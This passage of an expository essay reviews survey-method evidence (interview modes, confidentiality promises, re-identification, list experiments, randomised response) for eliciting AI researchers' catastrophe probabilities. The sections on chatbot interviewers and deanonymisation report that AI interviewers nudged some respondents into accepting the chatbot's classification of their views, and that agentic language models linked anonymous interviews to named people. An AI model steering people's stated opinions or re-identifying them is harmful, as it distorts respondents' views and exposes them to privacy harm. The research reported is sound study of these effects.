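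The institute contrasts the unconditional figures with Amodei's 25%, which it describes as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But his figure was for a vaguer and broader outcome, so the contrast is weak evidence about whether people give higher numbers under their own names.

Two panels that both hide who said what can differ by even more. Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3% for the same year, but a catastrophe has to kill roughly 800 million people in LEAP's question, compared with one million in theirs. LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, within the 13% to 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues'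 panel gave for its five most severe risks. The match is rough, because the panels used different definitions and Saeri and colleagues averaged their experts' answers instead of taking the median, but it suggests that most of the seventyfold gap comes from the size of the disaster in the question.

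## Survey experiments on self-administration and promises of confidentiality

Expert panels can hide an estimate from colleagues and readers, but someone still has to ask for it and store it. For decades, survey methodologists have run experiments on how answers are affected by who asks and by promises of confidentiality. Most of these experiments concern things people have done, such as taking drugs or cheating, rather than what they expect to happen. They are therefore a less direct guide to AI catastrophe probabilities, but researchers can check some of the answers against the truth.

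### A person, a recording or a web page

Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked university graduates about good and bad parts of their student records, such as honours and failing grades. They randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, then compared the answers with the university's files. Graduates who used the web form reported more sensitive information than those who spoke to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. Results for the automated telephone system fell between the two.

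Without files like these, researchers usually have to assume that people answer more truthfully in the setting that produces more admissions. That assumption is reasonable for failing grades, which few people would invent, but it doesn't work for AI catastrophe, because no file records what a respondent really believes and it isn't clear which answers would count as admissions. If a telephone poll of AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a web poll gave 10%, the telephone respondents might be hiding their worry, or the web respondents might be answering less carefully.

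Whether graduates found a question sensitive depended partly on what they had to report. A question about failing grades doesn't embarrass someone who never failed a course. Similarly, a question about extinction is probably harmless to a researcher who puts the probability at 5% and whose colleagues say the same. Suppose 90% of a department believes the probability is 5% and the other 10% believes it is 40%, but everyone in the second group tells an interviewer 10%. The average falls from 8.5% to 5.5% and the median stays at 5%, although each person in that group has understated her estimate by three quarters.

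Tourangeau and Yan (2007) reviewed such research in *Sensitive questions in surveys* and concluded that misreporting is common and depends mostly on the situation. Between 30% and 70% of people who tested positive for drugs underreported their use. The review is mildly encouraging for survey designers, who can change the situation more easily than the respondents' characters.

Even without an interviewer, the survey medium seems to affect what people disclose. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, pooled 460 comparisons from experiments with 125,672 people. People admitted to more sensitive behaviour on a computer than on paper. ESPAI uses a web form, so it has probably gained most of what a survey can gain from removing the interviewer. The results matter more for comparisons between ESPAI and estimates people gave aloud to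 a journalist or podcast host.

Interviewers also affect answers about opinions. According to ICMA, an association of local-government managers, the Pew Research Center found that the share of people satisfied with their family life was 18 percentage points higher by telephone than online. Telephone respondents were also 14 points more likely to say that gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination. The discrimination question is closer to one about AI catastrophe, because it asks for a judgment about the world and listeners may treat the answer as a sign of character. Someone who sees little discrimination may fear sounding callous, and so may someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%. But we can't tell from the 14-point gap which group was more candid.

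Baseler, Chen and Ginn (2026), in *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, randomly assigned small-business owners in Uganda to either an interviewer they had met in an earlier round or a new one, and to either a telephone or a face-to-face interview. Most answers hardly changed, but the owners gave more socially desirable answers to new interviewers. This may not carry over to AI researchers, because an interviewer they know may be a colleague whose good opinion they want to keep, whereas the familiar interviewers in Uganda had no other role in the owners' working lives.

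### When the interviewer is a chatbot

An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions without making the respondent face another person, which may suit awkward subjects. So far, most of the evidence concerns how comfortable people feel. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, a 2025 report on two pilot surveys, most respondents who answered follow-up questions said they were at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a person about topics such as crime and personal finances. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) describes 15 interviews, after which five people said they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or evaluating them. Some participants also gave shallower answers without a human listener to engage. Neither result shows that people answered more honestly, since they can feel comfortable and still misreport their views.

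Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, ran a randomised comparison of AI and human interviewers, measuring interview quality rather than candour. In the study, 41 university students discussed times when they had needed academic help, including times when they hadn't asked for it. They all used the same chat window and knew whether the interviewer was a person or an AI. The AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and collected about 65% more text.

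Students could press a button to skip a question. Five of the 20 interviewed by the AI did so, 22 times in total, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, but also note that the AI's many follow-up questions may have become repetitive. If politeness is the explanation, a human interviewer would get extinction estimates from more people than a chatbot would, but perhaps also more invented ones, from people who have no estimate and say 5% to avoid disappointing the interviewer.

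AI interviewers can also influence the answers. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots asked for more detail and categorized the answers during the conversation. The answers became more detailed, but some respondents tended to accept the chatbot's classification. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State's Democracy Institute, reports a similar trade-off among 2,243 US adults who discussed immigration and tariffs. A respondent who makes up a probability of AI catastrophe as she types could easily accept a chatbot's summary of her view as "around 10%".

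A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research reviewed this work in May 2026. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues cite one team that thinks AI interviewers may suit topics prone to social desirability bias, and another that found, in a study with 399 participants, that AI interviewers still lag behind human interviewers on sensitive questions. The task force concludes that the field needs more research on how AI interviewers affect people's trust, comfort and willingness to disclose.

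An AI interviewer that asks about AI catastrophe may be the product of a company with a stake in the answer, so respondents may still answer with an audience in mind even though no human is in the conversation. An Anthropic employee talking to a Claude-based interviewer might reasonably wonder which of her colleagues can read the transcript. A researcher who thinks AI companies are reckless might answer more bluntly to make a point.

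### What the organisers promise

Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, pooled the experiments on whether stronger promises of confidentiality improve survey response. They found no effect in general, but the promises helped slightly when the questions were about sensitive matters.

Promises of confidentiality can discourage people from taking part in a survey. Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990), in *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen* ("The influence of data-protection promises on willingness to take part in surveys"), approached 159 students in a German university canteen with a letter about a planned survey of student life. Some letters didn't mention confidentiality, some promised anonymity in one sentence, and some promised it at length and came with a data-protection leaflet. Fewer students agreed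 to take part as the promise got stronger.

A second experiment, with 48 students, suggests why. Those who received the leaflet expected more questions that they wouldn't want to answer. They also thought it more likely that their data would fall into the wrong hands, although the leaflet was meant to reassure them about this. The single sentence about anonymity had no such effect. Hippler and colleagues reason that people look for the motive behind a promise, and infer from so much emphasis on secrecy that the questions will be embarrassing.

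In the third experiment, randomly chosen residents of Viernheim received a letter asking them to take part in a survey. Of those who could be reached, 41.9% agreed if the letter didn't mention confidentiality and 22.2% if it came with the long assurance and leaflet. Twelve of the 14 people who agreed after getting the leaflet returned the questionnaire, compared with 16 of 26 in the other group, so the final response rates were 19.0% with the assurance and 25.8% without it. With about 60 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference in final response rates.

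All three surveys were about harmless subjects, and Hippler and colleagues recommend explicit assurances when a subject is already sensitive or people ask for them. It is less clear whether a survey about AI counts as sensitive. AI Impacts invited researchers to a survey about AI progress, and extinction came up only on the last page. A page of legal guarantees in the invitation might have made people suspicious about what was coming and changed who took part. Someone about to write 20% might also have inferred from it that people usually hide such answers.

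Hippler and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Singer, in which asking people to sign a consent form reduced participation. Among those who took part, a full promise of confidentiality reduced the number of sensitive questions they refused to answer. A survey's response rate may therefore be a poor guide to whether its promise of confidentiality worked.

### Anonymous or merely confidential

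Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, compared responses to an anonymous survey with responses to a confidential one, where the organisers could still link people to their answers. They gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had separate evidence about whether 79 of them had cheated. Among those who had cheated, 74% admitted it when the survey was anonymous, compared with 25% when it was confidential. This gap would be more than three standard errors wide even if only 40 of the 79 had cheated, with 20 in each condition.

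Ong and Weiss also told some students that a behaviour was common and others that it was rare, but this made no difference to their answers. Telling AI researchers that many of their colleagues are worried might therefore do little to make them more candid, and it would certainly give them a number or an attitude to copy.

The effect of anonymity on AI catastrophe probabilities is probably much smaller than 49 percentage points. Universities punish cheating, so a student who doubts the promise of confidentiality has a definite reason to fear admitting it. A researcher who tells AI Impacts that her probability is 20% faces no comparable penalty, though she might if her employer ran the survey. In a small field, the organiser may also be a friend, a future reviewer of her papers or someone who advises her funder, so she may worry about the organiser seeing her answer even if she trusts them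 to keep it confidential.

*Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led the students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate. It also made them more likely to take shortcuts when answering.

Anonymity can make survey respondents both franker and more careless. Suppose 20 of 100 students have cheated. In a confidential survey, ten of them admit it and nobody else claims to have cheated, so ten answers are wrong. In an anonymous survey, 18 of the 20 admit it, but 12 honest students carelessly tick the wrong box, so 14 answers are wrong. Anonymity has tripled the number of admissions, from 10 to 30, but made the answers less accurate.

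The two studies' results probably differ because the students faced different difficulties. A student who cheated knows that she did, so she only has to be willing to say so. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe takes some thought, and most respondents have little to lose by stating their estimate. For them, the carelessness that Lelkes and colleagues found may be a bigger problem than unwillingness to answer truthfully. The cheating study is probably the better guide for an employee of an AI company who believes she could lose her job for giving a high number.

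Which effect matters more also depends on the number of respondents. If answers are off by b on average and scatter around that average with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average of n answers is

b² + σ²/n.

More respondents reduce the second term, which contains the carelessness, but not the first, which contains the shading. Suppose people in a confidential survey understate by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points, as at the 2026 summit. Suppose anonymity reduces the understatement to 1 point but raises the standard deviation to 30. (Apart from the 24, these figures are invented.) The typical error in the average, in percentage points, is then:

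| Respondents | Confidential | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| 60 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 1.4 |

In this example, anonymity does not make the average estimate more accurate for a panel of 12, but it makes it much more accurate for a survey of 1,000. The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of anonymity because it assumes that careless errors cancel out, whereas errors about a small probability tend to raise the average.

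### A promise to 60 people who know each other

Respondents may doubt a promise even when they trust the person making it. Imagine that the organisers survey 60 people who work on AI safety. They publish every answer without a name, but list the respondent's employer (one of eight), role (research, engineering or policy) and seniority (junior, senior or head of a team). This allows 72 combinations for 60 people. If respondents fell into c equally likely combinations at random, the expected number with a combination to themselves would be

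n(1 − 1/c)ⁿ⁻¹,

where n is the number of respondents. With n = 60 and c = 72, this comes to about 26. The result depends heavily on how much the organisers publish:

| Published beside each answer | Combinations | Respondents expected to be alone in theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Role and seniority | 9 | 0 |
| Employer and role | 24 | 5 |
| Employer, role and seniority | 72 | 26 |
| All three, plus one of five countries | 360 | 51 |

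Real panels are less evenly spread. Several junior researchers at a large company may share a combination, while the head of policy at a small institute is the only person with hers. Senior people, whose private estimates readers would most like to know, are therefore likely to be the most exposed.

A respondent who is the only member of her group in the data still has some protection if the group is large. If a company employs 15 senior policy staff and one of them took part, a reader has a one in 15 chance of guessing which one. But the protection disappears if the reader knows who took part. In a small field that isn't hard to find out, because people mention surveys to each other, attend the same summits and sometimes co-author the published results.

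Guven and colleagues faced this problem with their 41 students. They published data about each interview but withheld the students' characteristics, because age, gender, region of origin, study programme and degree level together came close to identifying each person.

Organisers can instead publish results only for groups above a minimum size of, say, five or ten. Computer scientists call a dataset k-anonymous if each person in it shares her published characteristics with at least k − 1 others. A minimum of two would not protect answers if averages were published, since each member of a pair could work out the other's answer from the average and her own. With a minimum of three, two members of a group of three who told each other their answers could work out the third's.

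Readers can also work out one person's answer by comparing published averages. If six people at an institute give an average of 20%, and a separate table shows that the five without management duties average 14%, the sixth, the director, must have said 50%. Each figure looks harmless alone, so organisers have to check all the figures they publish in combination.

Summary statistics for a small group can narrow down what each member answered. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, where respondents could withhold their employer, the five who named MIRI had a mean of 80% and a median of 70% on one question. The median is the middle answer, so the two lower answers can be at most 70%, and the two higher ones can be at most 100%. Allowing for a little rounding, a mean of 80% then requires both lower answers to be at least 60% and both higher ones to be at least 90%. Anyone who knew that a particular person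 was among the five would therefore know that this person had answered roughly 60% or more.

Minimum group sizes also limit what a survey can report. In the panel of 60, the average employer has only seven or eight respondents, so a minimum of ten would rule out most comparisons of how worried staff are at different companies. The smallest groups, whose members may hold the most unusual views, are the first to be left out of the detailed results.

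### Comments that identify their authors

Minimum group sizes don't protect free-text comments. If a respondent supports her 20% estimate by describing a safety test that only three people worked on, she can be identified as one of those three even if the organisers withhold her job title. Colleagues may also recognise an argument she has made on a forum for years. Studies that collect written reasons, such as Delphi panels and LEAP, get more useful answers but put respondents at greater risk of being identified.

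Language models have made it much easier for strangers to identify anonymous respondents from their answers, which only colleagues could do before. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that widely available language models with web search could link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee. Li stresses that this took little effort or skill.

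*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied the same approach to all 1,250 interviews. In 53 of them, or about 4%, it found verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. The share is probably lower than Li's 25% because most professionals don't publish their work, which leaves less to match an interview against. AI safety researchers are more like the scientists, and many also write blog posts and argue in public. But survey comments are usually much shorter than interviews, which should make them harder to trace.

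Interview chatbots may add to the problem. They are attractive for sensitive subjects because respondents feel anonymous, but that feeling can lead respondents to reveal details that identify them. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people on a sensitive topic, confirmed that participants overshare with such chatbots. An AI tool that helped them edit their transcripts afterwards reduced identifying information without lowering the quality of the data.

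The risk of exposure can change answers even if nobody ever tries to identify a respondent, because she only has to think that someone might. In the simple model of approval, let π be the probability that she expects her audience to learn what she said. She then minimises (r − p)² + πλ(r − a)², which gives

r = (p + πλa)/(1 + πλ).

The researcher in the earlier example believes the risk is 30% but, with λ = 1, tells an audience that favours 5% that it is 17.5%. If she answers a survey and puts the chance of exposure at 4%, the share in the larger study, she reports a risk of 29%. If she puts the chance of exposure at 25%, Li's figure, she reports a risk of 25%. In this model, a modest doubt about the promise of confidentiality changes her answer little, but a serious doubt removes much of the promise's benefit.

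She also has to consider future models. Once the organisers have published her comments, they can't recall every copy, so a promise of confidentiality that holds against the language models of 2026 may not hold against those of 2030. The researchers who expect the fastest progress in AI have the most reason to doubt such a promise. If they also tend to give the highest probabilities of catastrophe, as LEAP's larger estimates for rapid progress would suggest, fear of re-identification would mainly affect people with high estimates and make the published figures too low.

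## List experiments and randomised response, tested against known truth

A promise of confidentiality can fail because the organisers hold each person's answer, and they can leak it or publish it with details that identify the person. Survey methodologists have devised ways to estimate how many people in a group would give a particular answer without the organisers learning any one person's answer. These methods need a statement that each respondent either agrees with or doesn't. For example, the organisers might want to know how many AI researchers would agree with "I think the chance of AI catastrophe is above 10%".

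### Counting statements

In a list experiment, the organisers randomly split the respondents into two halves. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a conference paper this year" and "I have worked for a government", and each person reports how many are true but not which ones. The other half does the same with those four statements plus a fifth, that they put the chance of AI catastrophe above 10%. If the average count is 1.9 for the short list and 2.3 for the long one, the difference of 0.4 means that an estimated 40% of respondents put the chance above 10%.

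This subtraction works only if respondents count the catastrophe statement honestly (the "no liars" assumption) and if that statement doesn't change how they count the other four ("no design effect"). Suppose one of the four is "I worry about how people will use my research". A respondent who would count it on the short list might decide that her worry is too mild to count when she sees it beside a statement about catastrophe. If one person in ten did this, the long list's average would fall by 0.1 and the estimate would drop from 40% to 30%.

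The method stops protecting people when all or none of the statements apply to them. A researcher who agrees with all five has to answer "five", which reveals that she puts the chance above 10%. She can hide this by answering "four". At an organisation worried about AI catastrophe, a researcher may instead want to hide a low estimate, but if she agrees with none of the statements, answering "zero" reveals that she puts the chance at 10% or less. Designers therefore look for harmless statements that seldom apply to the same person. For example, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, put paying union dues on the same list as giving money to the conservative Tea Party movement.

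### Letting chance hide the answer

Randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, relies on a chance device that only the respondent can see, such as a spinner. With probability q, it gives her the statement "I think the chance of AI catastrophe is above 10%". Otherwise it gives her the opposite, "I think the chance is 10% or less". She answers "true" or "false" without revealing which statement she got. If a share s of respondents put the chance above 10%, the expected share of "true" answers is

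y = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s),

and solving for s gives

s = (y + q − 1)/(2q − 1).

With q = 0.7 and 46% of respondents answering "true", the estimate is 0.16/0.4, or 40%.

The protection is only partial, because a "true" still makes it more likely that the respondent is worried. Organisers can hide more by moving q towards 0.5, where the answers would carry no information at all, but the estimate then gets less precise. With 1,000 respondents, 40% of whom put the chance above 10%, the trade-off looks like this:

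| q | Standard error, in percentage points | Chance that someone who answers "true" puts the risk above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.9 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 86% |
| 1 (a direct question) | 1.5 | 100% |

In a simpler version, called forced response, the respondent tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Half of the respondents should say "yes" whatever they think, so the estimated share is 2y − 1, where y is now the share of "yes" answers.

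The crosswise model needs no coin or spinner. The respondent silently answers both the catastrophe statement and an unrelated question, such as whether her mother was born in January or February, and reports only whether her two answers are the same or different. About one mother in six was born in those months. The formula is Warner's, with q replaced by 1/6 and y as the share who say "the same". If 56.7% say so, the estimate is again 40%. The protection depends on the organisers not knowing when her mother's birthday is, but they might know it in a field where many people are friends.

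Each of these methods estimates the share of people whose probability is above one threshold. The organisers have to repeat the exercise with other thresholds to find the median probability or how many people would say 50%.

### The price in precision

If n people answer a direct question and a share s agree, the standard error of the result (its typical chance error) is √(s(1 − s)/n). Warner's formula divides the chance error in y by 2q − 1, which gives √(y(1 − y)/n)/(2q − 1). For a list experiment in which the counts have variance v and half of the respondents see each list, the standard error is 2√(v/n). With a true share of 40% and v = 1, the standard errors in percentage points are:

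| Method | 1,000 respondents | 60 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Crosswise model with a one-in-six question | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Warner's method with q = 0.7 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| List experiment | 6.3 | 25.8 |

The organisers of the February 2026 summit published answers from about sixty leaders. In a group of that size, Warner's method would give a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 72%, and the list experiment would give one from below zero to above 90%. Neither is usable, since the same result could come from a group in which hardly anyone is worried or one in which most people are. The crosswise model is more precise, partly because it gives respondents less privacy. If a respondent answers "different", there is a 77% chance that they put the risk above 10%.

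List experiments are just as imprecise in practice. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculate that a typical list experiment has 14 times the variance of a direct question. It would need 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000 people, and 28,000 is more than AI Impacts invited to ESPAI in 2023.

Better designs can make list experiments somewhat more precise. If everyone answers two lists, with the catastrophe statement on only one of them, the variance roughly halves. That would reduce the list experiment's standard error in the table to 4.5 points with 1,000 respondents and 18 points with 60. Blair and colleagues describe a study that cut the variance by 88% by using official vote totals, but no such total exists for what AI researchers believe.

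A list experiment is imprecise, but it can still be the better choice if people distort their direct answers enough. According to the *Errata* to Blair and colleagues' paper, a direct question put to 1,000 people has to be off by more than 5.6 percentage points before a list experiment is likely to come closer to the truth. For a comparison of the two methods to have an 80% chance of detecting the distortion, the direct question would have to be off by about 16 points with the same sample size.

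Indirect questions also let respondents who want to influence the published result shift it further. In a direct survey of 1,000 people, one false "yes" raises the estimated share by 0.1 percentage points. Under Warner's method with q = 0.7, one false "true" raises it by 0.25 points. In a list experiment, someone with the long list who reports five when her honest count is two raises it by 0.6 points, and the organisers cannot tell which respondent did it.

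### A referendum and a list of convictions

In November 2011, Mississippi voted on whether to declare in its constitution that life begins at conception. A telephone poll a day earlier had found only 44% of likely voters planning to oppose the amendment, but 57.6% voted against it. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the official count for a rare check of indirect survey methods against the truth. They used public records of who had voted to draw a telephone sample of 2,655 people in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong. In those counties, 65.3% had voted "no".

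When asked directly, only 30% of respondents said they had voted "no", and almost 20% didn't know or refused to answer. Among those who said either "yes" or "no", 40% said "no". In the list experiment, respondents given the short list reported an average of 1.54 items, and those given the long list, which added having voted "yes", reported an average of 2.11. These averages imply that 56% voted for the amendment and 44% against, which is only slightly more accurate than the direct question.

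For randomised response, people tossed a coin at home and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 68% said "yes", which implies that 37% had voted for it and 63% against, very close to the official result.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried an endorsement experiment, in which a random half of respondents heard that the state's governor had campaigned for the amendment before they rated him. Lower ratings from this half suggest opposition to the amendment. After weighting the answers and averaging over the counties, the methods compared as follows:

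| Method | Error in the "no" share, in percentage points | Respondents who gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 23.6 too low | 19% |
| List experiment | 14.9 too low | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 6.9 too high | Under 1% |
| Randomised response | 4.0 too high | 13% |

This is the best result for randomised response on a question like one about AI catastrophe, since a vote expresses an opinion and the people hiding theirs feared disapproval rather than punishment. But the method doesn't seem to have worked quite as intended. Respondents first practised it on whether they had voted at all. Records showed that all of them had, so everyone should have said "yes" however the coin landed, but about 8% said "no". Interviewers then asked how the practice toss had landed, and 65% of those who told them said heads.

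The estimate depends heavily on what those people did with the second toss. Rosenfeld and colleagues' adjustment for respondents who said "heads" without tossing a coin lowers the estimated "no" share to 55%, still closer to the truth than the direct question's estimate. If 65% of respondents had instead treated the second toss as heads, the same answers would imply that about 90% had voted "no". "No" was also the embarrassing answer in this referendum, so anyone who said "no" out of confusion would have moved the estimate towards the true share by accident. Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for this in the county results and found no sign of it. The list experiment failed a statistical test of its assumptions, which may explain some of its error.

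Randomised response did worse in a German study, *Asking Sensitive Questions* (Wolter and Preisendörfer, 2013), based on face-to-face interviews with 552 people. All of them had a court conviction for a minor offence, so the true rate was 100%. Fewer than 60% admitted to a conviction, and randomised response did not produce a higher rate than direct questions. People with a strong need for social approval tended to misreport even more under randomised response, although hiding the answer should have made approval matter less. More experienced interviewers got more accurate answers to direct questions but less accurate ones with randomised response.

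The two results are hard to reconcile because the studies differed in country, subject and interview method. The Mississippi study is probably the better guide to what people would hide when asked about AI catastrophe, but it covers only one referendum. Neither study could measure how often an indirect method wrongly counts someone as having a trait, because everyone in the German sample had a criminal conviction and the Mississippi researchers knew only how each county had voted.

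### Honest people counted as cheats

In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) checked the answers of both guilty and innocent people. They recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them a chance to win $2 by rolling a digital die. Some had to predict the roll privately and then say whether they had been right. Only a sixth should have won, so any excess in the number who claimed to have won showed how many had cheated. Others won by rolling a six, and because the computer recorded their rolls, Höglinger and Jann knew who had lied. All participants were then asked whether they had reported honestly, either directly or through one of three versions of randomised response.

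About 25% of players cheated in the prediction game. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, compared with an estimated 28% under the crosswise model. The crosswise model's overall estimate of the cheating rate was also the closest to the true figure, at a little over 15%, while the direct question and the other two versions all gave less than 5%.

The crosswise model's estimate came closest to the true rate largely because the model wrongly classified about 11% of the honest players as cheats. Three quarters of the players were honest, so these false positives contributed about eight percentage points to the estimate, while correctly identified cheats contributed only seven.

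Cheating was rarer, at about 5%, when players had to roll a six, presumably because they realised the computer could have recorded the roll. Around 70% of the cheats admitted it when asked directly, and the overall rate estimated from the direct question was roughly right. The crosswise model overestimated the rate by about eight percentage points, again because it misclassified honest players as cheats, this time 12% of them.

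Random clicking would produce errors like these. Someone who picks "the same" or "different" at random has a 50% chance of choosing either, and the formula turns 50% into an estimate of 50%. If a share g of respondents click at random, a true share s therefore becomes

(1 − g)s + g/2.

When nobody has the trait and 22% of people click at random, the estimate is 11%. Höglinger and Jann couldn't establish the cause, but they suspect confusion more than carelessness, because players made no such errors when asked directly.

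In surveys about AI catastrophe, random clicking would distort estimates most in groups with lopsided opinions. If a fifth of respondents clicked at random in a department where 5% of researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, the crosswise model would estimate that 14% do, nearly three times the true share. With the same amount of random clicking in a field where the true share is 40%, it would estimate 42%, an error few people would notice.

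### When hiding the answer backfires

In the dice games, the forced-response version produced estimates of cheating below zero among honest players, which can happen only if some people who are told to say "yes" say "no". A player who hasn't cheated may dislike giving an answer that looks like a confession, even when the rules require it and the researchers know it means nothing.

AI researchers could feel the same reluctance. Suppose 40% of a group put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, and everyone tosses a coin, saying "yes" on heads and answering truthfully on tails. If everyone follows the rule, 70% say "yes" and the estimate is 40%. If a fifth of the sceptics who get heads say "no" because they are unwilling to endorse a claim they regard as silly, the share of "yes" answers falls to 64% and the estimate to 28%. If heads meant saying "no" instead, the same reluctance among worried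 researchers would push the estimate up.

Privacy can also protect people who lie. When the computer could have recorded the roll, cheats who were asked directly had good reason to tell the truth, because a lie might be discovered. Randomised response removed that reason. In this game, all three versions of randomised response produced fewer true admissions than the direct question, though the differences could be due to chance. This concern is probably weaker for AI catastrophe, since nobody could catch a respondent lying about her beliefs with either method.

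Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, warn that methods for reducing social desirability bias can backfire by confusing people or making a question seem more sensitive. A researcher who would willingly have typed "15%" into a box may wonder why the question is sensitive if she is first told to think of her mother's birthday. The German students who read a long data-protection leaflet before a harmless survey drew a similar conclusion.

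### Placebo statements

Researchers can check for false admissions without records by asking about something that almost nobody has experienced. In *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann (2021) asked 2,607 students in Mainz and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel whether they had ever had dengue fever, received a donated organ or caught Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The true rates were practically zero, but the crosswise model gave estimates of up to 15%.

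Wolter and Diekmann traced the errors partly to people who rushed. The typical Swiss respondent took 13 minutes over the whole questionnaire, but some finished in under two. Errors also arose because the answers to the unrelated questions about birthdays and house numbers did not always match the rates the formula assumed. Correcting the estimates by asking people whether they had clicked at random didn't help enough for Wolter and Diekmann to recommend it.

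List experiments did better in the same surveys, with no significant sign of false admissions in five of six tests. Earlier results had been less encouraging. Wolter and Diekmann describe a list experiment in Singapore, by Riambau and Ostwald, which implausibly estimated that 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner by the prime minister. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran list experiments on language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and a placebo statement produced no such error. All the models showed some approval of mass surveillance.

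Random counting distorts a list experiment much as random clicking distorts the crosswise model. Respondents who pick a number at random average 2 on the short list, which runs from zero to four, and 2.5 on the long list, which runs from zero to five. The difference is 0.5, so careless respondents pull the estimate towards 50%. In practice they may not choose evenly among the numbers, which could be one reason results vary so much between studies.

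*The Misreporting Trade-off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* (Kuhn and Vivyan, 2022) checked list experiments about voting against official turnout records in New Zealand and London. The lists did not get more non-voters to admit that they hadn't voted, but they wrongly counted more voters as non-voters. These errors offset the lies of actual non-voters, which made the turnout estimates look more accurate. The standard statistical tests did not detect the errors. Direct questions produced less error overall, even though some people lied in answer to them.

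The crosswise model has the weakest record, since it produced false admissions in both the dice games and the placebo surveys. The evidence on list experiments is mixed. Forced response had one impressive success, in Mississippi, but did no better than direct questions in the dice games. AI researchers would presumably follow the instructions more easily than the average online panel member, but bored respondents can click at random whatever their education.

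### How large the bias usually is

Indirect questions are only worth their drawbacks if people substantially distort their direct answers. Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments from 92 papers in which researchers had expected people to hide or exaggerate something, and compared each result with that of a direct question. On average, the direct question gave a figure 3.5 percentage points lower than the list experiment where researchers had expected people to understate, and about 12 points higher where they had expected people to overstate.

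The size varied by subject:

| Subject | Direct question compared with list experiment |
|---|---|
| Having sold one's vote | 8 points lower |
| Support for an authoritarian regime | 14 points higher |
| Having voted | 7 points higher, but possibly zero |
| Prejudice about race, religion or sexual orientation | No clear difference |

Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no gap for prejudice. The finding is relevant to questions about AI catastrophe because they also ask for opinions that other people may judge harshly. The large gap for authoritarian regimes comes from places where the wrong answer can lead to prison. Blair and colleagues argue that bias arises only if respondents have an audience in mind, think it could learn their answer, believe they know which answer it prefers, and expect to suffer for giving another. A typical machine-learning researcher filling in a confidential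 web form probably doesn't meet all four conditions, but an AI company employee answering her employer's survey easily could.

These averages are some reason to expect a modest bias in surveys like ESPAI, but they don't rule out a large one. In Blair and colleagues' model, the likely difference for a new subject on which researchers expect understatement ranges from 26 points lower to 19 points higher. Many of the experiments were also too small to be very useful. In 98 of the 264, a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth than the list experiment did.

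The averages would measure bias only if the list experiments were accurate. If some respondents counted carelessly, false admissions account for part of the apparent understatement, and the true bias is even smaller. Records suggest much larger biases for some behaviour. Bursztyn and colleagues report that people admit to less than half of the business tax evasion, benefit fraud and cheating that other sources reveal. People can be penalised for those acts, but normally not for giving a probability of AI catastrophe.

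A gap of 3.5 percentage points in a list experiment means that about 35 people in 1,000 gave a different yes-or-no answer. It doesn't show how far anyone's stated probability moved. A researcher who believes the chance of AI catastrophe is 60% but says 15% has understated it by three quarters, yet she still answers correctly when asked whether it is above 10%. Most of the understatement in a worried group could go unnoticed unless the organisers also asked about higher thresholds.

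### Why more admissions may not mean more honesty

Most researchers who test indirect methods have no records to check the answers against, so they assume the method that yields the most admissions is the most accurate. The dice games and placebo statements show that this assumption can fail even for cheating, where everyone agrees which answer is embarrassing.

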